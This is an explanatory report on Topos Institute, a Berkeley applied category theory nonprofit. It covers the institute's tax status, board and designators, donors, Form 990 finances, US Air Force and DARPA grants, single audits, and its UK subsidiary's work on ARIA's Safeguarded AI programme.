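# Topos Institute: funding, nonprofit structure and governance

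## What Topos is, its nonprofit status and who governs it

Topos Institute is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research in applied category theory. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes structures by how they relate and combine. Applied category theory uses these ideas to model real systems, such as an epidemic spreading through several cities or a program made of many interacting parts. Two mathematicians, David Spivak and Brendan Fong, incorporated the institute in October 2019 after ten months of preparation, according to its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). Spivak had been a research scientist at MIT and had founded a data integration company, Conexus AI. Fong, the institute's chief executive, had trained at Oxford, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT.

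Topos Institute's stated mission is to "shape technology for public benefit by advancing sciences of connection and integration". Safety was part of the case for this work from early on. The 2021 report presents precise and controllable models as a protection against dangerous errors in large computer systems, and announces a summit that May on new foundations for AI safety. The institute had no payroll in its first year, when it spent $89,299. A later tax return lists 19 employees for calendar year 2023, but that includes everyone paid wages at any point in the year, so the staff at any one time was probably smaller. Spending had reached $2.46 million by the year to September 2025, according to Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which include a British subsidiary, Topos Research UK. Research accounted for $1.11 million of the $1.25 million that Topos spent on its programmes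 in the year to September 2024, while about $75,000 went to workshops and conferences and $66,000 to teaching materials.

### Form 990 and the fiscal year

Much of the public evidence on how Topos runs itself comes from Form 990, the public yearly return that US tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The main form covers income, spending, the board and the best-paid staff. Among the attached schedules, Schedule A shows whether the organisation has broad enough support, Schedule B covers large contributors, and Schedule O contains written explanations.

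Topos's accounting year ends on 30 September, and the IRS numbers its forms by the year in which the accounting period starts. Topos Institute's *FY20 Form 990*, which covers October 2019 to September 2020, is therefore on the 2019 form, and the return for fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) is on the 2023 form. A few entries, including pay, follow the calendar year instead, so the salaries on the fiscal 2024 return are those of calendar 2023.

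### Legal form and tax exemption

Topos is a California nonprofit public benefit corporation, the form that state law provides for secular charities. Unlike the for-profit companies that are also called "public benefit corporations", it has no shareholders. Incorporation alone brings no federal tax exemption, so Topos applied to the IRS for one through Adler & Colvin, a San Francisco law firm. In its determination letter of January 2020, the IRS (2020) recognised the institute as exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, effective 9 October 2019, and confirmed that donors could deduct their gifts.

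The California Franchise Tax Board's *Exempt Acknowledgement Letter* (2020), dated 16 June, approves Topos's state tax exemption from the same October date, based on the federal letter. It lists Topos's accounting year as ending on 31 December, while the IRS letter lists 30 September. Topos has always filed its federal returns for years ending in September, so the December date looks like a clerical error or a default entry.

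The IRS classed Topos as a public charity under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi), which covers organisations that normally get a substantial part of their support from government or the general public. A 501(c)(3) organisation that is not a public charity is a private foundation. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and work under much tighter rules on dealings with insiders, and their donors face lower ceilings on deductions.

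### The public support test

An organisation usually meets that standard by showing that at least one third of its support over five years counts as public. Government grants and money from other publicly supported charities count in full. A gift from anyone else counts only up to 2% of the organisation's total support, so one or two rich donors can't make a charity "public" by themselves. An organisation with less than a third but at least 10% can still qualify if its circumstances show that it seeks and serves a wide public.

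Based on figures in Topos Institute's fiscal 2024 return, the cap for fiscal 2020 to 2024 is $123,349. If a private donor gave $500,000 in that period, $123,349 would count as public support and the remaining $376,651 would not.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions and grants over five years | $6,123,305 |
| Private giving above the cap | −$1,563,604 |
| Public support | $4,559,701 |
| Total support (contributions, plus $44,157 of investment and other income) | $6,167,462 |
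| Public support as a share of total support | 73.9% |

Fees for research and similar work, $280,465 over the period, fall outside both sides of the fraction.

Topos passes easily, since the excluded private giving would have had to be about 2.6 times as large to push the share below a third. Public research money helps, with governments supplying $980,445 of the $1,775,919 in contributions and grants in fiscal 2024 alone. But large donors have also mattered. The donor or donors who gave above the cap must have given at least $1.69 million in total (the excluded sum plus one capped share), or 27% of all support.

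Topos left the percentage line on the return blank, almost certainly because it was still in its first five tax years. Schedule A has a box for such organisations, with an instruction to skip the percentage, because the IRS gives new charities five years to build up their support. Topos's exemption began in October 2019, so its first five tax years were fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, and the only tick on that page of the schedule fits this box. Fiscal 2025 is the first year for which Topos has to calculate the percentage and meet the required level.

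### The board

The founding board consisted of Spivak, Ilyas Khan and Edward Kmett. Khan, the founder of Cambridge Quantum Computing, was the chair. Kmett was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and a prominent figure in the programming language Haskell. ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit returns, first lists Wesley Phoa as a board member in fiscal 2022 and Blake Borgeson in fiscal 2024. Khan, Phoa and Borgeson are also major donors, directly or through a foundation.

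Topos reported five voting directors for fiscal 2024, four of them independent. Its return doesn't list the five separately, but names seven people, because the form also asks for officers and well-paid employees. Khan, Phoa, Kmett and Borgeson were unpaid, and a note in Schedule O refers to "four uncompensated members of the board", so they are clearly the independent directors. The fifth director must be one of the three paid people: Fong, Spivak or Evan Patterson, a research scientist. Spivak is by far the most likely, because he has been on the board from the start, while Fong was not on the founding board and is not on the fiscal 2020 list at all. Fong therefore seems to run the institute without a vote on its board, which is common enough among American charities. At Topos Research UK, by contrast, the Charity Commission's *Trustees TOPOS RESEARCH UK* lists Fong as one of three trustees,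 with Khan again as chair.

Form 990 counts a director as independent unless they draw a salary from the organisation, earn more than $10,000 from it as a contractor, or have certain business dealings with it, directly or through relatives. Donors can count as independent however much they give. The four-out-of-five figure is therefore good evidence that paid staff do not control the board, but it is not evidence for or against donor influence. In California, people whom a public benefit corporation has paid for their services in the past year, together with their close relatives, may hold no more than 49% of its board seats. Topos is well within that limit, with one paid director out of five.

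Topos reported that Khan spends 0.3 hours a week, or about 18 minutes, on the job, and that the other three unpaid directors spend one hour a week each.

At least one office has changed hands since fiscal 2024, when Phoa was treasurer and Spivak was secretary. Topos Institute's *David Spivak*, a staff page with entries up to September 2026, lists Spivak as "Treasurer (US)". Spivak had held both offices until fiscal 2022. Phoa may still be on the board, since a director can give up an office and keep the seat. Topos Institute's *Team* page still lists both Phoa and Borgeson as major donors.

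In June 2023 Shaowei Lin, a mathematician with a Berkeley doctorate in algebraic statistics, became director of research, and Spivak became senior scientist and fellow to concentrate on research, according to Topos Institute's *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023). Lin has since left that post, and his profile in Topos Institute's *Call for 2025 Summer Research Associates* now gives his title as "Director of Research (Alum)".

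### The two designators

According to Schedule O, Topos Institute has no voting members, but it has "two named designators", each with the right to elect one director.

California's Corporations Code allows a nonprofit's bylaws to give a person or an outside body, called a designator, the right to fill a board seat. That right does not make the designator a member, and it does not include the rights that legal members have to vote on mergers and on winding up the corporation, or to sue on its behalf. Unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise, the designator can remove the director in that seat without giving a reason, which gives the designator real influence over how the director behaves. The director still owes the corporation the same duties as every other director.

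The designators can fill two of the five seats on Topos's board. Topos has no members to elect the other three directors, so the board presumably chooses them itself. The designators do not seem to have a veto either. An organisation whose board needs outsiders' approval for any decisions must report this on Form 990 and explain it in Schedule O. Topos gave no such explanation, so it presumably reported that no approval was needed.

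The fiscal 2024 return does not identify the two, though "named" suggests that the bylaws do. The return also does not show whether they are founders, donors or institutions, or which directors, if any, owe their seats to them. The most likely place to find the names is the bylaws or the Form 1023 to which Topos Institute's *Legal information* page links. Form 1023 is the application for tax exemption, and applicants have to attach any bylaws they have adopted. Until the names are known, the count of four independent directors needs a small caveat, because a director who is not on the payroll could still depend on one person to keep the seat.

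### Audit, conflicts of interest and pay

Topos has an audit committee of four: Brandon Liu (chair), David Balaban, Grace Lyo and Mai Nguyen. None of them was a director or officer in fiscal 2024. California requires a charity to have an audit committee only once its yearly revenue reaches $2 million, excluding government grants that it must account for to the funder. Topos's revenue without those grants was under $1 million even in fiscal 2025, so state law does not appear to be the reason for the committee. Its US federal grants do require an additional audit, called the single audit. The accounting firm Clark Nuber audits the American accounts and also prepares the tax returns, as is common at small charities. Management reviews each return, and every director receives the final version before it goes to the IRS.

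Directors and senior managers must disclose potential conflicts of interest and any ties to related parties, and the board reviews these periodically. ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions on the fiscal 2020 return but not on the next four. The flag covers several kinds of dealings with insiders, including loans and business contracts, and does not show which kind this was. If it was a loan to the institute, at most $3,251 was outstanding at the end of the year, because that was the total of Topos's liabilities.

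The board, or a committee of it, must find the chief executive's pay and benefits "just and reasonable" before approving them. California charity law requires this review and uses the same phrase. The board also periodically compares other senior managers' pay with salaries at other tax-exempt organisations. The returns show the following pay, with retirement and other benefits after the plus sign.

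| | Calendar 2021 | Calendar 2022 | Calendar 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Fong | $115,001 + $8,656 | $116,272 + $19,981 | $131,275 + $19,323 |
| David Spivak | $115,001 + $9,624 | $123,451 + $12,345 | $126,308 + $12,719 |
| Evan Patterson | not listed | $111,734 + $5,587 | $124,359 + $6,218 |

The two founders, Fong and Spivak, started on the same salary, and for a year Spivak earned more than Fong, the chief executive. Fong's salary rose by 13% in 2023, all of it in base pay, but he still earned only about $7,000 more than a research scientist.

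## Income since 2020 and the private donors

Topos took in $9.17 million in its first six fiscal years and spent $7.95 million. Yearly income grew more than tenfold and fell only once, in fiscal 2024. Private donors supplied nearly all of the money at first, but by fiscal 2025 governments supplied 65% of it.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Private gifts and grants | Government grants and contracts | Fees, interest and other | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
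|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $256,371 | $256,371 | none | none | $89,299 | $169,072 |
| 2021 | $938,060 | $487,212 | $211,848 | $239,000 | $671,858 | $435,274 |
| 2022 | $1,449,330 | not separated | not separated | $5,314 | $1,131,868 | $752,736 |
| 2023 | $1,973,631 | $1,076,635 | $871,304 | $25,692 | $1,700,639 | $1,025,729 |
| 2024 | $1,830,535 | $795,474 | $980,445 | $54,616 | $1,901,519 | $954,745 |
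| 2025 | $2,717,916 | $915,693 | $1,765,342 | $36,881 | $2,456,173 | $1,216,488 |

For fiscal 2022, ProPublica gives only a combined figure of $1,444,016 for private and government money. The fiscal 2020 figure is almost certainly all private, because government research grants mostly reimburse costs and Topos Institute spent just $11,053 on its programmes that year.

### Early income and the $239,000 in fees

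By spring 2021 Topos Institute had raised about $1.6 million: $947,260 in research grants and contracts, $608,574 from foundations, $47,300 from companies and $19,630 from individuals. It was seeking another $240,000 for that year. Its tax returns show less, $1.19 million for the two years to September 2021, because cost-reimbursement research grants, which repay allowed costs after the institute incurs them, count as income only as the money is spent. If a funder awards $300,000 over three years and Topos spends $100,000 of it in the first, only that $100,000 counts as income for the year.

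Topos Institute's *FY21 Form 990* reports $239,000 in "program service fees", a quarter of that year's revenue. A charity earns these fees by doing its normal work for a customer, and the entry's business code is for scientific research and development. The customer was probably the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose contract paid for Evan Patterson's open-source software for scientific models. The institute's 2021 report describes no other funding as a contract. The return does not name the payer, though, so Georgia Tech may have paid only part of the sum.

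Government grants made up 23% of revenue in fiscal 2021. Because Georgia Tech is a state university, the fees may also have been public money, which would bring the public share to 48%.

### How governments became the main source

Private donors still provided more revenue than governments in fiscal 2023, 55% against 44%, according to Topos Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended September 30, 2023*. In fiscal 2024, private giving fell by 26% to 43% of revenue, while government income rose by 13% to 54%. Private giving recovered by 15% in fiscal 2025, but its share fell to 34% because government income grew by 80%, reaching 65% of revenue.

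The share of revenue from US federal agencies fell from 53% in fiscal 2024 to 34% in fiscal 2025, according to Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Years Ended September 30, 2025 and 2024*. It fell mainly because income from other sources more than doubled, from about $860,000 to $1.79 million. Based on those percentages, federal income fell by only around 5%, from about $970,000 to $924,000. If other income had stayed flat, the federal share would still have been 52%.

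Topos's government income from sources other than US federal agencies rose from almost nothing in fiscal 2024 to about $841,000 in fiscal 2025. Most of the growth came from Britain, where its subsidiary, Topos Research UK, received $582,279.

Spending followed the same pattern. The two organisations together spent 29% more in fiscal 2025 than Topos had spent the year before. The UK company, which spent $630,615, accounts for all of the increase. The American institute's own spending, excluding a grant to its subsidiary, fell by 4% to $1,825,558.

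### Reserves and restricted gifts

Topos had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $1,216,488 at the end of September 2025. Of this, $1,028,205 had no donor restrictions and can serve as a general reserve. Topos held $1,010,034 in cash and certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank deposits), so it could use most of the reserve quickly.

The unrestricted reserve has grown in dollars every year since 2022, but spending has grown faster. At each year's rate of spending, the reserve would have lasted for the following periods, based on figures in Topos Institute's *Financial Statements for the Years Ended September 30, 2024 and 2023* and the later accounts.

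| End of September | Unrestricted net assets | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $648,290 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | $908,590 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | $923,792 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | $1,028,205 | 5.0 |

The UK company holds $123,951 of the latest figure, an amount equal to its unrestricted surplus for fiscal 2025. The American institute had an unrestricted deficit of $19,538 that year, but it would have had a surplus if it had not granted $96,125 to its UK subsidiary.

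The fiscal 2023 accounts refer to Topos Institute's "current reduced liquidity", although it had a surplus of $272,992 that year. The likely reason is that it had just moved $500,000 into certificates of deposit. Its cash fell by $158,301, and the accounts did not count the certificates as money available within a year. The phrase does not appear in the next year's accounts.

Restricted gifts make a single year's results harder to interpret. Topos may spend such a gift only on the purpose or in the period the donor set, but it counts the whole gift as income when the donor pays or firmly promises it, which can be a year before Topos spends it. This timing explains the $70,984 deficit in fiscal 2024. Topos had a surplus of $15,202 on its unrestricted money that year, but it used $86,186 more in restricted gifts than it received.

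Donors have since restricted more of their giving. New restricted gifts nearly tripled, from $109,729 in fiscal 2024 to $319,043 in fiscal 2025, and Topos still had $188,283 of restricted money at the end of the year, up from $30,953 a year earlier. Unrestricted private giving, which Topos can use most freely, fell 37% in two years while total income grew. It went from $943,152 in fiscal 2023 to $685,745 in fiscal 2024 and $596,650 in fiscal 2025. The last figure may include some restricted gifts, because Topos records a restricted gift as unrestricted if it meets the donor's terms within the same year.

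### Conditional grants not yet counted as income

Topos Institute counts a conditional grant as income only once it meets the grant's conditions, usually by doing the work. At the end of September 2025 it had $2,364,354 in conditional grants and contracts that it had not yet counted, more than three times the $715,379 of a year earlier. The rise in fiscal 2025 reversed most of the previous year's fall from $2,694,953 in September 2023.

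The $1,979,574 fall in between is hard to explain. Conditional grants shrink as Topos does the work and earns the money, but its entire government income in fiscal 2024 was $980,445, so something else must account for at least $999,000. A funder may have ended or reduced an award, or Topos may have changed what it counts. The original fiscal 2023 accounts describe the money as due over three years, while the later accounts use two. If the 2024 figure leaves out money due in a third year, the real drop was smaller.

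Topos earned $1,765,342 from governments in fiscal 2025 and still ended the year with $1,648,975 more in conditional grants than it started with. Unless the change in counting also contributed to that increase, Topos must have gained roughly $3.4 million in new or extended awards during the year.

If spread evenly over two years, the outstanding grants would bring in about $1.18 million a year, or 48% of what Topos spent in fiscal 2025. The grants make its income more predictable, but Topos can't draw on them as it can on its reserve, because it generally has to do the work and pay the costs before it is repaid. US agencies can also audit the costs they have repaid.

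### The named donors and grant-makers

Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists six major donors:

- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar
- Margaret Morgan and Wesley Phoa, who appear as one donor
- Quantinuum, a quantum computing company
- Stanhill Foundation
- Blake Borgeson

The same page lists grants for Topos's programmes from six non-government bodies: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), Mozilla, Chevron, the AI safety nonprofit Atlas Computing, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of wealthy donors. The page has no amounts or dates.

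In its 2021 report, Topos Institute named both Tallinn and McCaleb as donors through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a gift listed under one of their names and a grant listed under the fund may be the same money. The Centre for Effective Altruism supported Topos through its Long Term Future Fund and also paid for the May 2021 summit on AI safety.

Much of the private money Topos Institute received in its first two years must have come through publicly supported charities. The public support test counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, which was $19,109 in the fiscal 2021 return. This cap doesn't apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities. A handful of funders had supplied most of the roughly $744,000 in private money, yet Topos excluded only $58,271 of it from public support.

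By fiscal 2024 the excluded amount had grown to about $1.56 million. Large donors may have started giving directly, or the accounting firm that took over the returns may have classified them differently. Either way, the test is a poor measure of how much Topos depends on rich individuals, because their money can count as fully public if it passes through another charity first.

### The nine contributors of fiscal 2024

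The public copy of Schedule B shows how much each large contributor gave, but no names. Topos Institute listed nine contributors for fiscal 2024, who together gave $1,672,215, or 94% of all contributions and grants that year.

The two largest amounts, $619,317 and $359,303, are almost certainly US federal awards. They total $978,620, which is $1,825 less than the institute's total income from government grants. They make up 53.5% of revenue, which fits the 53% federal share in the accounts. Topos Institute's *FY24 Single Audit Reports* (2025) cover the year's spending of federal awards, which provides a separate check. The names on the two entries could be federal agencies or universities that passed on federal money.

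The other seven gave $170,000, $156,000, $122,627, $81,840, $75,000, $50,000 and $38,128. Together they gave $693,595, or 87% of private giving. They could be people, companies or foundations, and the public copy does not connect any amount to a name.

Smaller private gifts added about $102,000. The contributor list probably omits some fairly large gifts, because a charity that meets the public support test may list only contributors who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions. That threshold was $35,518 for Topos, and the smallest amount listed is just above it.

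No single private entry exceeded 9.3% of the year's revenue. But the three largest together made up 56% of private giving, so losing one or two of these donors would hurt the institute's finances. Private giving could be more concentrated than this, because one person can give through more than one entity.

### Donors on the board

Two of the six major donors, Tallinn and McCaleb, have no evident link to the fiscal 2024 board. Phoa and Borgeson were directors, and the other two donors are linked to the chair, Ilyas Khan. The 2021 report lists Stanhill Foundation together with Khan's name, and Khan's company, Cambridge Quantum Computing, merged with Honeywell's quantum computing business in 2021 to form Quantinuum. Three of the five voting directors, a majority, therefore were major donors or had links to them. Edward Kmett and David Spivak had also given money by 2021, though all individual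 gifts by then totaled only $19,630.

Donors often sit on the boards of small American charities, and they have good reason to watch how their money is spent. But they could steer research towards their own interests, and staff might hesitate to disagree with people whose gifts help to pay their salaries. These risks could apply to at least one relationship at Topos Institute, which named Cambridge Quantum Computing as its only corporate sponsor in 2021. The company also collaborated on Spivak's research programme and supported it in kind, and its chief executive chaired Topos's board at the time. A conflict-of-interest policy needs to handle cases like this, although these ties do not show that the company influenced the research.

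If the four largest private entries on Schedule B for fiscal 2024 all came from the four donors with links to directors, those donors gave $530,467, or 29% of revenue. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower. Governments supplied 54% of revenue. But private gifts may matter more than their share suggests, because they include nearly all the money that Topos can spend as it chooses.

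In its fiscal 2024 return, Topos Institute says it will openly discuss any potential conflicts of interest that directors and managers disclose, including those that are only apparent, and resolve them under its own policies. The description does not mention whether a director with a conflict must leave the discussion or abstain from voting, or whether a large gift counts as a conflict.

ProPublica shows a conflict-of-interest flag for Topos only in fiscal 2020. Form 990 counts founders and substantial contributors as insiders along with directors, so Topos appears to have had no reportable deals with its directors or large donors from fiscal 2021 to 2024. An ordinary gift to the institute would not count as a reportable deal.

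The fiscal 2020 transaction remains unexplained. On that year's return, Topos Institute counted all three of its directors as independent, and a director with a reportable transaction would normally lose that status. If both entries are correct, the other party was probably someone else the form counts as an insider, such as a large donor. Topos spent so little that year that any payment was small by later standards.

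## US defence research grants

Topos spent $978,619 of US federal money in fiscal 2024, equal to 51% of its expenses that year, and all of it came from the Department of Defense. Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* (2025) list $619,316 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research for the US Air Force and Space Force. The other $359,303 came through the University of Florida, almost certainly from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for high-risk research. The two amounts match the two largest unnamed entries on that year's Schedule B to within a dollar.

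### How a cost-reimbursement grant works

A cost-reimbursement award sets a funding limit and a time period for a research project. Topos pays the salaries, travel and other costs itself, then requests reimbursement.

Defence grantees usually claim payment on a standard federal form, the SF 270. The Air Force Research Laboratory, AFOSR's parent body, publishes a template for its awards, the *Model Assistance Instrument*. Under this template, the office administering an award approves each payment request "provisionally". NGA, the Pentagon's mapping and satellite imagery agency, tells its grantees to claim monthly. Topos's own terms may differ. Under a pass-through award, where federal money arrives through another recipient, Topos bills the university and the university bills the agency.

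Waiting for repayment can strain a small institute. At the end of September 2024, Topos was owed about $278,000 of federal money, equal to 3.4 months of its federal spending, and had $378,378 in cash. Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* describe its grants receivable as federal money due through a pass-through entity. If that applies to the whole $278,000, the University of Florida owed Topos more than three quarters of what Topos had spent on the Florida awards that year. The university may have paid slowly, or Topos may have billed late. A year later, the federal money owed to Topos had fallen to about $77,000, or one month of spending.

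Research also has indirect costs, such as an office, an accountant and an office manager, that don't belong to any one project. Topos pools these costs and recovers part of them by adding a percentage to the direct costs of certain grants. The percentage is provisional until the final rate is known. For example, if Topos spends $100,000 directly on a project and the provisional rate is 40%, it claims $140,000. If the final rate is 37%, Topos has received $3,000 too much, and it records the correction in the year it learns the final rate.

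Topos could have avoided this by taking a flat rate, which was 10% in fiscal 2023, but Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* (2024) show that it chose not to. It probably declined because the rate was too low. In fiscal 2024 its management and general costs came to 52% of its programme costs. Some of them would not qualify for repayment under any rate, but a 10% rate would have left private donors to cover most of them.

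Topos may also have to return reimbursements for any costs that a later audit disallows. It refunded $30,000 of a grant in fiscal 2024, but its accounts do not name the funder, so the refund may be unrelated to a federal award.

### The awards

| Award | Source | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA9550-20-1-0348 | AFOSR | $296,508 | $99,829 |
| FA9550-23-1-0133 | AFOSR | $50,935 | $148,529 |
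| FA9550-23-1-0376 | AFOSR | $2,752 | $331,693 |
| FA9550-24-1-0012 | AFOSR | none | $39,265 |
| SUB00003037 | University of Florida | $115,916 | $25,814 |
| SUB00003357 | University of Florida | $391,893 | $333,489 |
| 2216871 | National Science Foundation (NSF) | $13,300 | none |
| Total | | $871,304 | $978,619 |

AFOSR money grew by 77% between the two years, while the Florida money fell by 29%. The NSF, a civilian agency, made only one award in these two years, from its mathematics and physical sciences programme, and it was too small to pay a researcher for long.

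The middle part of an AFOSR grant number is the federal fiscal year of the award, so the four grants date from 2020, 2023 (two grants) and 2024. The 2024 audit lists a single period for all the defence awards, from 15 September 2020 to 14 September 2026. The start date must belong to the 2020 grant. The end date probably belongs to FA9550-23-1-0376, because a three-year grant ending then would have started on 15 September 2023, and Topos spent only $2,752 on this grant before the fiscal year ended two weeks later.

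### What the Air Force pays for

Co-founder David Spivak leads at least two of the four AFOSR projects. Spivak's *Grants* lists the 2020 award as "Functorial Dynamics and Interaction" and FA9550-23-1-0376 as "Structure and Dynamics of Working Language". The other two are not on his list, so one or more of his colleagues probably lead them.

Both of Spivak's projects use polynomial functors, a tool from category theory that can describe anything that shows an output and then accepts one of several inputs. For example, a program with two screens, one with three buttons and one that asks for yes or no, has the polynomial y³ + y². Each term represents a screen, and its exponent is the number of choices on that screen. Maps between polynomials can describe how such systems connect, or how one controls several others. Under the 2020 grant, Spivak used polynomials to model changing systems, decisions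 and the movement of data between databases, and wrote a book on the subject with Nelson Niu. AFOSR also funded a supplement on collective decision-making, which may be why Topos was still spending money from this grant in fiscal 2024.

The later project has a broader and more philosophical aim. In its proposal, *Structure and dynamics of working language* (2022), Spivak asks how language, including DNA and programming languages, moves physical things. When someone says "pass the salt", for example, an arm and a salt shaker move. Spivak wants a mathematical account of how this happens at every scale. Several of the proposal's eight objectives are much closer to engineering than this question is.

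One line of work concerns behavioural contracts, which specify precisely what each part of a system will do. If every part meets its contract, the mathematics should guarantee that the whole system meets its own, even if the connections between the parts change. Another line of work concerns splitting a programming task into smaller tasks, giving them to separate agents and combining the answers.

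The eighth objective is to explain how devices with continuously varying voltages can compute in reliable digital steps. Spivak's answer uses attractors, the states that a system settles into and stays near despite noise. Two devices work together reliably if the second responds only to which attractor the first is in, not to its exact voltage. Research on this question has continued with Tony Wehbe's post *Composition of attractor lattices*, which Topos Institute published in January 2026, although the grant may not have paid for it.

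The Air Force has practical reasons to fund mathematics this abstract. AFOSR's *Information and Networks*, a page about one of its research teams, links foundational work in mathematics and information science to autonomy, cybersecurity and tracking objects in space. Spivak addressed his proposal to AFOSR's programmes in control theory, information science and cybersecurity. He also noted that companies had used several of his earlier papers.

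He had worked with military funders for years before he founded Topos. The Office of Naval Research funded three of his proposals, dated 2008, 2010 and 2013, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded three more, dated 2012, 2016 and 2018. NASA paid for a joint project with Honeywell on how to support safety claims about systems built from smaller systems. NSF did not fund a proposal he wrote in 2015.

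Some of the personal ties are also old. Spivak wrote in the acknowledgements of *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) that the book would not exist if Tristan Nguyen and Dave Balaban had not noticed his work and encouraged him. Nguyen was one of the three AFOSR programme officers named on the 2022 proposal. Balaban, whom Spivak called a scientific partner, is probably the David Balaban on Topos's audit committee. If so, one of the committee's four members appears to be a long-standing colleague of a founder, though such ties are common in a small field.

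### The Florida awards and DARPA

Neither audit names the federal agency that provided the Florida money. Both awards carry the federal listing number 12.910, which DARPA uses for research and technology development, and this suggests that the money came from DARPA. Topos Institute also thanks DARPA as a grant-maker, though none of its direct awards in the two audits came from DARPA.

The programme is less certain, but the best candidate is ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling), through which DARPA paid for software to help scientists build, check and update their models. Topos Institute's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) describes similar work on new software for collaborative scientific modelling, which epidemiologists were already testing. One case study was the interaction of influenza and COVID-19 in California that winter. But the report's account of this software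 does not connect it to DARPA, and the two Florida awards could come from different programmes.

Topos researchers have also worked with the University of Florida on robots. Topos Institute's *Topos researchers win Best Paper Award at AAAI Fall Symposium 2023* (2024) reports a prize for a paper by Angeline Aguinaldo, Evan Patterson and three collaborators at Florida and the University of Maryland, including James Fairbanks. Their method stores the state of a robot's surroundings as structured data and treats each action as a rule that rewrites part of that data. It is unclear whether either Florida award supported this work.

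### The single audits

A single audit checks whether an organisation has followed the rules of its federal awards. ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* gives the threshold as $750,000 of federal spending in a year. Topos had its first single audit for fiscal 2023, so it presumably spent less than that in federal money in fiscal 2022, or at most 52% of revenue. The tax data for that year do not settle the figure.

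The auditor, Clark Nuber, reported no problems for fiscal 2023. For fiscal 2024 it again gave a clean opinion, meaning that Topos had complied with the rules in all material respects, but it found one "significant deficiency" in how the institute checks which costs it may charge. That is a weakness serious enough for the board's attention, though less severe than a "material weakness". The errors were small:

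- Topos put a cost that the rules do not allow into the indirect pool.
- It accounted for two subscriptions incorrectly.
- It recorded a service fee in the wrong period.
- It bought two items and charged only one to the pool, but charged the sales tax on both.

Clark Nuber questioned $3,494 in total, or 0.36% of the year's federal spending. The funding agency decides whether Topos has to repay questioned costs. The finding covers every defence award because the awards share a pool of indirect costs, so a wrong item in the pool can raise the charge to all of them. The auditor tested only a selection of costs and warned that there could be other questionable costs.

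Topos agreed with the finding. It had already created a tag for unallowable costs and retrained its office manager. It promised to add a second check of transactions by February 2025, review costs at least every quarter, and remind lead researchers of the rules in March 2025. It also planned to draft its indirect cost proposal earlier, at the end of the fiscal year.

These are sensible fixes for clerical errors, but there may be no public test of whether they worked. Topos Institute lists single audits only for fiscal 2023 and 2024, and it probably did not need one for fiscal 2025. The federal government raised the threshold for requiring a single audit to $1 million for fiscal years starting on or after 1 October 2024, the day Topos's fiscal 2025 began. Topos's federal income that year was about $924,000. The auditor's report on the fiscal 2025 accounts, dated May 2026, also no longer mentions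 the government auditing standards that a single audit requires.

This leaves a gap in the public evidence, because only the single audits break federal spending down by award. Federal income fell only slightly in fiscal 2025, even though the smaller Florida award had nearly run out the year before. Other awards must have made up most of any loss, but the accounts do not show which.

### After September 2026

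All the defence awards in the 2024 audit were due to end by 14 September 2026, unless AFOSR or the university extended them. The most important is FA9550-23-1-0376, which brought in 18% of Topos's revenue in fiscal 2024. It is the only current grant in applied category theory on Spivak's undated list, which shows no successor.

AFOSR closed its open call for proposals on 23 March 2026 because of a new mandatory review under an executive order on federal grants, according to *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research* (2025), an entry on HigherGov, a site that tracks government funding. AFOSR has since issued a new call, its *Broad Agency Announcement*, so the closure did not exclude Topos permanently, but it may have delayed any renewal not already under way. The $2.36 million in conditional grants that Topos held in September 2025 may include US awards that run past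 September 2026, but the accounts do not divide that sum by country or funder.

### Military money and public benefit

Topos names AFOSR and DARPA as funders on its website and publishes its audits, but it does not seem to have discussed publicly whether defence money suits an institute that works for public benefit. Topos Institute's *Form 990* for fiscal 2024 lists the ethics of technology research as one of the institute's main subjects, so it would be natural for Topos to explain why it accepts the money.

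The nearest thing to a justification for this funding is a remark in Spivak's 2013 book, six years before Topos existed. He thanked ONR and called its funding of basic research "an excellent way of ensuring that the US remains a global leader". His argument is based on national interest and does not address Topos's later mission.

A better argument would be that the work is general. None of the eight objectives in Spivak's 2022 proposal is about a weapon, and software for modelling epidemics has civilian uses. But anyone can use general tools, including the armed forces, and AFOSR says in its 2026 call that it wants research results to support Air Force and Space Force needs. Spivak's proposal credits Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication and secrecy with both helping the US and its allies win the Second World War and laying a foundation for the information age.

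## British government money and the UK company

The British government money that Topos Research UK received in fiscal 2025 almost certainly came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, although the accounts do not name the source. The company, based in Oxford, works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

### Why ARIA pays category theorists

Safeguarded AI has £59 million to spend on mathematical tools for checking the work of AI systems. In the original plan, people would write a model of the setting where an AI will act and a specification of what must not go wrong there. An AI would then propose a way to act in that setting and prove that it meets the specification. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, so people would not have to trust the AI.

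Brendan Fong, the chief executive in Berkeley, uses the British power grid as an example in FreakTakes' *A category theory inspired BBN*, an interview about how Topos works. AI could help run the grid more efficiently, but a failure could kill people. Topos wants engineers and other experts to first build a precise shared model of the grid, then test the AI's proposals in it.

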